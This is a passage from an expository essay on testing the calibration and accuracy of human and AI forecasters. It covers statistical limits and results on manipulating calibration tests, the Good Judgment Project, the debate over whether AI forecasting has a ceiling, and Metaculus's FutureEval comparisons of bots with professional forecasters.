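These numbers apply only if the questions are independent, and forecasting questions are often related. Say a forecaster gives each of a party's 20 candidates a 70% chance of winning. A national swing could help or hurt most of them together, so 19 might win, or only eight. Either result would make the calibration curve look bad, even if 70% was the best possible forecast for each candidate.

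Kadane and Lichtenstein showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that a forecaster who does not learn each outcome before making the next forecast can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if he regards them as independent. Many tournament questions are open at the same time, so a single surprise that affects many of them can make a good forecaster look miscalibrated.

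If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the required number of forecasts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, and the 1,850 forecasts become about 5,400. Adding questions about the same few events hardly helps, since a thousand questions from one group with that correlation provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

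### Passing the test without knowing anything

A large enough record of good calibration on independent questions rules out luck, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could still produce one by choosing probabilities to pass the calibration test.

The theory began with Dawid's 1982 theorem about forecasters' certainty that they are calibrated. The theorem covers any set of days picked by a rule that uses only earlier information. Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that a forecaster could be calibrated in fact, whatever the weather did, rather than only in his own opinion. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a one-page reply, showed that no fixed forecasting method can guarantee this. An adversary who knows the method and controls the weather can always make the chance of rain different from the forecast. For example, when the method gives a 30% chance,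 the adversary makes it 80%, and when the method gives 90%, the adversary makes it 10%.

The adversary wins because he can work out each forecast in advance. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows how a forecaster can prevent this by choosing partly at random, and so guarantee good calibration without any knowledge of the weather. Even if the adversary knows the method and every past forecast, he doesn't know today's random draw.

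Foster and Vohra give a short proof in their later survey. They treat forecasting as a game in which the adversary wants the calibration error to be high and the forecaster wants it to be low. Suppose first that the forecaster can see the adversary's plan, including the odds of any dice the adversary intends to roll. Each day the forecaster can work out the chance of rain under the plan and state it to the nearest percentage point, and over a long enough period the frequencies of rain will match the forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all plans, without the forecaster seeing any of them. In rock-paper-scissors, similarly, a player who knows her opponent's habits can at least break even on average,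 and so can a player who knows nothing and picks each move at random with equal probability.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a strategy, simple enough to carry out by hand, that passes a cruder test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. This amounts to predicting with certainty that tomorrow will be the same as today. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 1,000 days his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain. His strategy would fail a check against a calibration curve, because many of his 100% forecasts are wrong, but Foster and Vohra's randomised strategy would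 pass that check as well.

Better tests don't solve the problem. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and is nearly certain to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can pass it with the same near-certainty. Foster and Vohra's survey explains the result, whose proof again uses the minimax theorem. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a secret test amounts to a random choice among known ones. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that unlimited data don't help either, so long as the test uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed.

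*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. Before the first day, the expert must submit a complete theory, containing the forecast they would make after every possible history. Few human experts could write down such a theory, but a frozen AI forecaster comes closer, because a tester can run it on invented histories. Foster and Vohra warn that a test of this kind can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, so its practical value is doubtful.

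### How much of this matters for a real AI forecaster

No real system could use the most powerful of these strategies. In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer proved that an ignorant forecaster can simultaneously pass every calibration test a computer could run, but no computer could carry out the forecasting scheme. Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers into primes, a problem so hard that commercial encryption depends on it. Most of the strategies also adjust each forecast in response to earlier outcomes, which a bot can't do if it enters 300 forecasts before any of them settle.

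Real developers can achieve good calibration in much simpler ways, such as forecasting base rates or recalibrating, without any bad intentions. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a system knows much about the future, though bad calibration on enough independent questions is still strong evidence of a fault.

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a better calibration score by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with questions in blocks of three. The first is whether a coin will land heads, the second is certain to settle as no, and the third is certain to settle as yes. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks the coin probably won't land heads exactly 50 times, so her ECE is about one point. A strategist also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads,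 he says 50% on the second question too, though he knows the answer is no. If it lands tails, he says 50% on the third, though he knows the answer is yes. Exactly half of his 50% forecasts come true, so his ECE is zero. But his Brier score is worse, at 0.167 compared with her 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the existing calibration measures they examined reward this sort of misreporting. Proper scores don't reward it, but they measure more than calibration. The researchers instead calculate the error on random subsets of the questions and average the results. The strategist gains little because he no longer knows which past errors he needs to cancel. The researchers proved that an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest anyone could achieve.

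Later work has mostly removed the remaining incentive to misreport. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs measures that give no reward for misreporting when the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no reasonable measure can achieve this when outcomes arrive along the way, because honest forecasts sometimes look badly calibrated by chance. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coins, which all come up tails, as happens about once in a thousand times, and then forecasts ten events that are certain to happen. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% will look perfectly calibrated, while an honest one will not. But the paper also constructs measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially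 as the record grows. A contest that collects every forecast in advance can therefore remove the incentive entirely, and a long-running one that reveals outcomes along the way can make it negligible.

### Comparing two forecasters

A good Brier or log score can't prove that a forecaster knows the true probabilities either, because nobody knows what the best achievable score is. Foster and Vohra point out that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster in isolation.

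Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time, to any desired precision. Both experts start with even odds of being the informed one. After each question, the tester looks at the probability each expert gave the actual outcome and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two. If a bot gave it 60% and a human gave it 40%, the odds move by a factor of 1.5 in the bot's favour. An uninformed expert can't easily cheat, because if his opponent knows the true probabilities, he has at most a 5% chance of ever being ahead by 20 to one, whatever strategy he uses.

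Metaculus's head-to-head score uses the same ratio, so C's average lead of 17 over B on 100 questions corresponds to odds of over 20 million to one. But B was perfectly calibrated and C was not. The test shows whose forecasts were closer to what happened, so calibration has to be tested separately. Winning also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is an expert in any absolute sense. Foster and Vohra describe another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, which shows that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

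*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed a cross-calibration test, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. For example, the tester could collect all the questions on which the bot said 90% and the human said 80%, and see how many of the events happened. If 80% of them did, the human knew something that the bot missed, even if the bot's 90% forecasts came true 90% of the time overall. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass no matter what the others do, and that false experts will fail except in a mathematically small set of cases.

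### Calibration within groups

The same idea applies to types of question. The first section described a hypothetical bot that does well overall but gives coups a 2% chance when they happen 6% of the time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which this bot would fail. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in some large collection, even if the groups overlap. The paper's main concern is discrimination, for instance in loan decisions, where a model can be calibrated for the whole population but not for a minority. It proves that for any collection of sufficiently large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

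Building such a predictor may be easier than verifying it. By the formula above, exposing the bot would take about 140 coup questions with 2% forecasts, including about eight actual coups. Each additional group needs its own sample. An analyst who tests 100 groups at the 5% level should also expect a perfectly calibrated forecaster to fail about five of the tests. If the analyst tightens each test to keep the overall rate of false alarms near 5%, telling 88% from 90% would require about 4,300 forecasts per group instead of 1,850.

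In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues went further and framed the problem as a game. A tester sees a case and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the forecaster's probability. The forecasts pass if no tester from a specified class can tell the two apart. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) makes this precise by requiring that each tester accept real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most a small margin.

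The almanac forecaster, who says 30% every day, is easy to catch this way. Suppose it rains on half of all winter days and a tenth of all summer days, with the two seasons equally long. A tester could accept only wet winter days. These make up 25% of the real cases but 15% of the simulated ones, so the almanac fails for any margin below ten points. Dwork and colleagues describe a hierarchy of such games, which get harder for the forecaster as the tester gets more access to it, and show that the strictest versions require a lot of computation. A panel of human Pros would be a natural tester for an AI forecaster. If they could reliably tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones using only information from before the forecast date, the system's forecasts would be missing something the Pros know.

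### Testing a claim of superhuman calibration

Suppose events given a 90% chance happen 88% of the time when the best humans make the forecasts and 90% of the time when a bot does. An analyst would need about 3,800 forecasts from each side to show that the two frequencies differ, if the questions don't overlap. This is twice the earlier figure, because chance now affects both records, and it covers only one bin. A full comparison over ten bins could take tens of thousands of independent questions. The analyst could use fewer by testing for one specific fault, such as forecasts that are too extreme throughout, since every bin then contributes to the same test, but this might miss other faults.

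No individual human is likely to have answered that many questions, so the opponent would probably have to be an aggregate, such as a large public crowd or a prediction market. The developers should fix the questions, the bins and the version of the system before the first forecast, so that they can't choose a flattering test afterwards. The analyst should give both sides the same questions, start time and recalibration, correct each side's calibration error for chance, and treat related questions as a group when estimating the margin of error.

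Showing that a bot is more accurate than people takes far fewer questions than showing that it is better calibrated. If the bot's forecast is 90% and the humans' is 80% on about 100 independent questions, the outcomes will usually show which is right, and the log score combines the evidence from all their disagreements. Developers who want to show that their system is superhuman would therefore do better to start with accuracy and report calibration alongside it.

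Even a large record may not be enough to show that a forecaster is calibrated at very small probabilities. A bot could produce 9,900 forecasts of 0.1% in a day, but if many of them depended on the same few wars or market crashes, they would amount to far fewer independent tests. A team of human experts could not answer 9,900 such questions carefully, so there would be no human record to compare with the bot's.

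## How good the best human forecasters are, and how much room is left above them

Weather forecasters have the best-known record of human calibration. In the United States they have attached probabilities to public rain forecasts nationwide since 1965, and they find out the next day whether it rained. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. It concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities, "reliable" being the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

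The pundits in Tetlock's study did far worse. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out that the pundits had no reward for accuracy, no training in probabilities, no practice and, perhaps most importantly, no quick and clear feedback. They tested whether people with these advantages could be calibrated about politics too.

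### The Good Judgment Project

The data came from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. The Good Judgment Project, an academic team, did so well in the first two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. The forecasts covered 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it avoided events it thought had a chance below 10% or above 90%. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability.

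On average, the forecasters gave a 65.4% chance to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about two percentage points. An earlier review of the research had estimated nine. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, trained people working alone by 2.0, and trained teams by 0.7. The effect of the training lasted all year. People who had forecast for two or three years were no better calibrated than first-year forecasters, and those who rated themselves as experts on a question did about as well as everyone else.

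The half a million forecasts cover only 344 questions. If all the forecasters had always agreed, luck in how those questions turned out could easily have moved the hit rate by two or three points, so the data can't reliably distinguish slight overconfidence from perfect calibration. The comparison between trained and untrained people is more trustworthy because both groups faced the same questions.

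The forecasters were worst calibrated when they felt sure. They claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but these came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened were especially poor.

Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with Murphy and Winkler's meteorologists, who had a Brier score of 0.13 when forecasting rain for the next day. The volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and the Brier score measures more than calibration. Splitting the tournament scores into calibration and resolution wouldn't fully fix this. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual formulas suit repeated forecasts of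 one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to contests that mix topics and time horizons and let people update their forecasts.

These figures cover all the volunteers, and the superforecasters did better. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) describes how the project picked its top performers each year and put them in elite teams. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but that didn't happen in either of the two years the paper covers. The paper attributes their performance to their ability and thinking style, their skill at the specific task, their motivation, and the stimulating company of the elite teams.

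Part of the superforecasters' advantage was that they could predict further ahead. According to a September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, the 2015 study found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI Impacts quotes a different comparison, that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters were at 100. Both results can be true because the first is about resolution and the second is about overall accuracy. AI Impacts adds that the advantage might not hold for other kinds of question, such as the weather.

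### Bias, information and noise

Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* recounts that in 2015 the usual explanation for superforecasters' accuracy was that they had learned to overcome their cognitive biases. In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, proposed a more detailed account. Their model divides a forecaster's performance into bias, a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low; information, how closely the forecasts follow outcomes; and noise, variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes.

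Suppose a forecaster faces many questions, and 30% of the events happen. If she always says 40%, she is biased, and her expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if she always said 30%. If she says 10% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, depending only on her mood, her forecasts are right on average but noisy, and her score is 0.04 worse than if she always said 30%. If she instead uses relevant information to choose between 10% and 50%, and the events happen 10% of the time when she says 10% and 50% of the time when she says 50%, her score is 0.04 better. The noisy and informed forecasters give the same numbers equally often, so nobody could tell them apart until the questions settled.

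The project improved forecasts by training people, putting them in teams, and finding the most talented. Mellers (2014) reported that all three methods improved both calibration and resolution. Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise contributed to the success of all three with surprising consistency, so the earlier explanation based on bias was at best incomplete.

Noise can't fall below zero, so reducing it can improve forecasts only so much. Developers can easily remove some of a system's noise by running it several times and averaging the answers. An AI forecaster could therefore close part of the gap to the superforecasters just by being more consistent than most people. To do much better than the superforecasters, it would need information that they don't have or can't use.

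### Why crowds are too cautious

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were slightly overconfident as individuals, but the average of many people's forecasts tends to be underconfident. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for this in 2014.

The first is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, so random errors near the ends don't cancel out. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One person overestimates the odds fivefold and says 99%, and another underestimates them fivefold and says 79%. Their forecasts average 89%. Taking the median of a larger group mostly avoids this problem.

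The second reason applies to the median too. Suppose three analysts each start by giving a minister a 50% chance of resigning, and each then learns a different, independent fact that doubles the odds. Each analyst says 67%, which is suitably cautious given what they know, so the average and median are also 67%. But someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by eight and say 89%.

The remedy is to push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula is

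extremised forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is 3, then 67% becomes 89%. The right value depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps. If all three analysts had read the same fact in the same newspaper, 67% would have been correct and extremising would have done harm. Another paper that Satopää and colleagues published in 2014 describes a method that takes this overlap into account and, as Moore and colleagues explain, also gives older forecasts less weight.

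Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list new aggregation algorithms among five reasons their project won the tournament by a wide margin each year, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. A simple average of a crowd's forecasts is therefore a weaker benchmark than a better aggregate of the same forecasts. A bot that beats the simple average may only be doing what a one-line formula would have done. Applying the same correction to both sides, as FutureSearch demands, would reveal this.

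### How much calibration is left to improve

The calibration of prediction markets has been measured too. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared two betting markets with several cheaper ways of predicting American football games, including a contest in which fans competed for cash prizes, a poll of online workers who earned three cents per prediction, and two formulas. The first formula always gave the home team a 58% chance. The second added to that 58% half the difference between the home team's winning percentage and the visitor's over their last 16 games, so a home team that had won 75% of its games got a 70.5% chance against a visitor that had won 50%.

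| Method | Calibration error | Resolution | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports market | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Fans' contest | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss formula | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Three-cent poll | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Always 58% for the home team | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the Brier score. Squaring the other two columns gives the calibration and resolution terms in Murphy's split. The Las Vegas market's calibration error of two points therefore added only 0.0004 to a Brier score of about 0.21, and TradeSports' five points added 0.0025. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score is around 0.126. Even if its calibration were as poor as TradeSports', perfect calibration would lower its score only to about 0.1235.

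The best human forecasts on ordinary short-range questions leave very little calibration error for a machine to remove. The main exception is at the extremes, where people who claimed certainty were wrong one time in six.

The three-cent poll shows how easy poor calibration is to correct. It was the worst calibrated of the six methods, but it had as much resolution as the markets, and on paper, recalibrating it would have brought it level with Las Vegas. That probably overstates how good the online workers were, since their record covers a single season and the Las Vegas record covers three decades. Still, a machine that beats the best humans by much will have to do it through better resolution.

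### The case for a ceiling

In a passage of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident about teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. They argue that human limitations are seldom as serious in real-world tasks as they are in chess. In many tasks, including forecasting, they think much of the error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and humans are already close to the limit.

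The football study is the main numerical evidence for this view. Goel and colleagues found that the markets' predictions of the final margin between the two teams were typically off by 13.3 points. The win-loss formula was off by 13.7, only 3% worse, and the fans' contest was only 1% worse than the markets. In baseball, which has far more statistics to study, the market and the formula both had a root-mean-square error of 0.49.

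One objection is that sports leagues try to keep games close. To address this, the researchers repeated the football analysis on games between a strong team and a weak one, which made up 37% of the total. The simplest formula did worse on these games, but the win-loss formula was still within half a point of the markets.

They also looked at the opening weekends of 97 films, since nobody tries to make box office takings unpredictable. They compared a popular play-money market with a formula based on how many screens showed the film and how many people searched for it online. The market was typically off by a factor of 1.9 and the formula by a factor of 2.0, a difference of 6% on a logarithmic scale. The researchers concluded that "there may be rather severe limits to prediction".

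Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote that paper, applied the lesson to AI in July 2026. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI forecasters to become only slightly superhuman over the next couple of years, though he allows that this limit may not hold for a true superintelligence. He rejects the wider conclusion that Kapoor and Narayanan draw. He thinks AI will eventually become wildly superhuman at most things, and that forecasting is a bad test of this because it leaves so little room for skill. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

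### The reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in August 2026. He argues that the 3% figure looks small only because football is so unpredictable. Going from the 58% formula to the win-loss formula reduced the typical error by 0.8 points, and going from there to the markets reduced it by another 0.4. So the markets' extra knowledge was worth half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard. The ratio is the same.)

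The table supports him. Squaring the resolution figures gives about 0.029 for Las Vegas and 0.020 for the win-loss formula, so the market had roughly 50% more resolution, although rounding makes that ratio uncertain. The difference barely shows in the RMSE because most of the RMSE comes from the part of a football game that neither method could predict. Goel and colleagues could answer that total error is what matters to someone making a decision. They doubt that differences of a few percent would change many choices in business or policy.

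Alexander makes a similar point about films. The formula's data on screens and searches already separate a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film, so the formula that the market is compared with already includes most of the easy gains.

Alexander's other argument is that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. Compared with always saying 50%, the football markets improved the Brier score by 0.04, while Metaculus Pros improve it by 0.13. He concludes that the Pros have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest there is to remove. He explains that even the best team in a league might have only a 90% chance of beating the worst, whereas a forecaster can be over 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

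This comparison depends on what share of the questions resolve no. If 70% do, as on Metaculus's main feed, the base rate alone accounts for 0.04 of the Pros' 0.13 gain over saying 50%. If 80% do, as in one of the site's tournaments for bots, it accounts for 0.09 and leaves only 0.04 for everything else the Pros know. In football, always giving the home team 58% gains less than 0.01 over saying 50%. With 80% of questions resolving no, the Pros' advantage over the base rate would therefore be only slightly larger than the football market's.

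Even if the full 0.13 reflects skill, it measures what forecasters have already achieved, while Kapoor and Narayanan's claim is about how much improvement is still possible. The Pros' remaining Brier score of about 0.12 could be almost all chance or mostly ignorance, and the mix probably varies by question. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve very little chance, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough could work out nearly all of the answer today. Reeves's comparison with next month's weather fits a close election much better than it fits the jobs question.

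Alexander also reports a result that counts against his argument. He asked an AI system to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from two much larger markets, and it reported almost no improvement. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

### Testing the anchors

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how good a forecaster could possibly be, using a scale loosely based on Metaculus's results. GPT-4 scores 0, the Metaculus crowd 25, the Pros 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then proposes three "anchors". In each, he supposes that the best possible AI will surpass the best humans by as much as something else surpassed its predecessor. He says the anchors are rough, and that he guessed some of the numbers and relied on AI for some of the arithmetic.

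The first anchor is the improvement from simple formulas to markets in the 2010 study, which puts the best possible AI at 56. The second is Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters whom he places at 50. If AI can beat them by as much as they beat ordinary professionals, it will reach 65. The third comes from chess, where computers can now give the best humans a handicap of 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, which is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then adds a similar multiple of the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros to get 85.

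He then imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. On average, the three hypothetical AIs would assign it probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%.

Those numbers are averages, and they understate how far the AI's individual forecasts differ from the market's. If half the events happen among questions the market puts at 50%, a calibrated AI's average forecast for the events that happen is 50% plus twice its resolution, so an average of 54% means a resolution of 0.02. An AI could achieve this by forecasting 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, if the events happened at those rates. The last column of the table uses the formula from the previous section to estimate how many independent questions of this kind it would take to show that such an AI knows more than the market.

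| Anchor | Average forecast for events that happen | Equivalent split of the market's 50% questions | Brier score (market: 0.25) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas to markets | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 | about 100 |
| Samotsvety | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 | about 65 |
| Chess | 62% | 75% and 25% | 0.19 | about 30 |

The second AI would predict the market's toss-ups about as well as Las Vegas oddsmakers predict football games. That would be a considerable achievement, since the market price on these questions favors neither outcome.

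The arithmetic behind the first anchor is sound. Reducing the RMSE by 3% on these questions would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.235, equivalent to an average forecast of 53%. A 6% reduction gives 56%, and Alexander's 54% lies between the two. No one knows whether the next improvement in forecasting will be the same size as an earlier one.

The other two anchors are much less certain, because both depend on Samotsvety's score. Alexander took their score of 50 from the team's own track record page, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. With 40, the second anchor falls from 65 to 45, well below the first. The chess anchor, which adds three times the gap to Samotsvety's own score, falls from 95 to 55.

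Chess is also a poor guide to irreducible uncertainty, because it has none. Both players can see everything relevant on the board, so any shortfall is a failure of calculation. Grandmasters are three pawns short of the best possible play, but we can't infer from that how much of next year's news is already determined.

### What would distinguish a plateau from further progress

Alexander thinks one more year of results will give a good idea of who is right and two will be decisive. He estimates that bots are improving by 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, a bot that had just matched the Pros' score of 35 would reach 56 about 23 months later. If the best bots were still within a few points of the Pros by then, on the same questions, Kapoor and Narayanan would look right. If the bots had passed 56, the ceiling would have to be higher than the first anchor suggests.

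Results between those two would take longer to interpret. A bot that could only split the market's 50% questions into groups of 55% and 45% would need nearly 800 of them to prove that it had any information beyond the market's forecast. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and bots, has only about 50 questions in total. Telling the first anchor's AI from the second's would take around 2,000 questions. A flat line on a graph could also have causes other than a natural limit, such as developers running out of useful training data or human forecasters improving by using AI themselves.

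Another test doesn't require waiting for better bots. If a forecast already reflects everything anyone could know, no other forecaster's opinion can improve it. Researchers could therefore apply Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test to the best bot and the Pros. If the test showed that the Pros knew something the bot had missed, the bot would be below the ceiling. Finding that the Pros added nothing wouldn't prove the bot had reached the ceiling, though, because everyone might be missing the same information.

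By this standard, individual humans have never been at the limit, since their pooled forecasts are better. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this by specifying teams in their prediction, so a bot that beat individual entrants in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 did not refute them. A fair test would need a team of trained forecasters working together and an agreed margin for "meaningfully" better. The two sides would also have to agree on which automated tools are "simple", because a human team that can consult its own AI forecaster should rarely lose by much.

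## Live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, is the closest thing to a fair test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. It compares a team of bots with a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters. Both teams forecast the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so the bots can't have learned the outcomes from their training data. In the first four comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the professionals led by 9 to 20 points per question. In the two comparisons from 2026, their lead was too small to distinguish from luck.

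### How the comparison works

Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus, describes the spring 2026 round in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). From January to April, Metaculus released a new question every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Entrants included 173 bots, and 297 questions counted towards the scores. Two of these were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March.

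Ten Pros answered about a third of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list, subject to some scheduling constraints, and 99 of them counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which might otherwise have copied them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, and both sides were scored on the forecasts in place when the question closed. A Pro who forecast on the first day and never updated the forecast would therefore have relied on older news than the bots.

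Metaculus picks the ten members of the bot team by their scores on the questions the Pros don't answer. If it picked the ten best bots on the shared questions, some would have made the team by being lucky on those questions, and the team would look better than it is. Under this rule, cassi and jonahSingerbot missed the team in spring although they finished in the top ten over all 297 questions, and two other bots took their places.

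The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If a question has several possible answers, Metaculus takes the median for each and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For a quantity such as the price of petrol, it averages the members' probability distributions. It then calculates the head-to-head score, which is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the Pros did better.

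Developers could change their bots during the season, for instance by switching to a newer model. The score therefore measures how well bot developers did over a few months rather than the performance of any single, unchanged system.

### The results so far

Metaculus reports the first five results in the table, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December, adds the sixth. The 95% interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. The last column converts each score into the typical ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it.

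| Round | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | almost 100% |

(The summer interval is an estimate that follows from the score and its p-value of 0.935.)

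The bots' apparent decline during the first year is partly due to a change in the questions. The 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on the numerical and multiple-choice questions it added in 2025. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025. The intervals are so wide that the bots' true level might have been about −15 all along.

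The bots improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. This is about four times the standard error of the change, so it is much too large to be luck. They also improved on yes-or-no questions alone, from −14.8 to −2.5. The series has no comparison with Pros between those dates, so the improvement may have been sudden or gradual.

Better language models explain some of the improvement, but developers also got better at building systems around them. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, most of which search the news, run the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of these bots came 18th in the spring 2026 tournament, after at least one had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament for which Metaculus gives a ranking. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that building a good system around a model improves its forecasts about as much as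 nine months of progress in the underlying models.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The near-ties in 2026 don't show that this projection was too cautious, because it was for models running a standard prompt, while the ten bots that nearly tied were mostly custom-built.

### Why a near-tie does not show equality

A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. The summer result therefore gives no reason to think the Pros were better, but it doesn't rule that out, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots trailed by almost nine points, and that gap wasn't statistically significant either.

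The interval is more informative than the p-value. In spring it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros might really have been almost five points better, or the bots about two points better. The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are close. Pooling the two rounds, weighted by precision, gives the Pros a lead of about one point, plus or minus three.

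Someone who wants to show that the teams are equal first has to say how small a difference would be too small to matter. Suppose the two sides agree on one point, which is about the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 69.3%. The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the score, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To narrow it to one point either side, Metaculus would need

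99 × (3.62/1)² ≈ 1,300 questions

At 99 questions a round and three rounds a year, that would take more than four years, and hardly any of the original bots would still be in use by the end. Even if the Pros answered every question in the tournament, it would take over a year.

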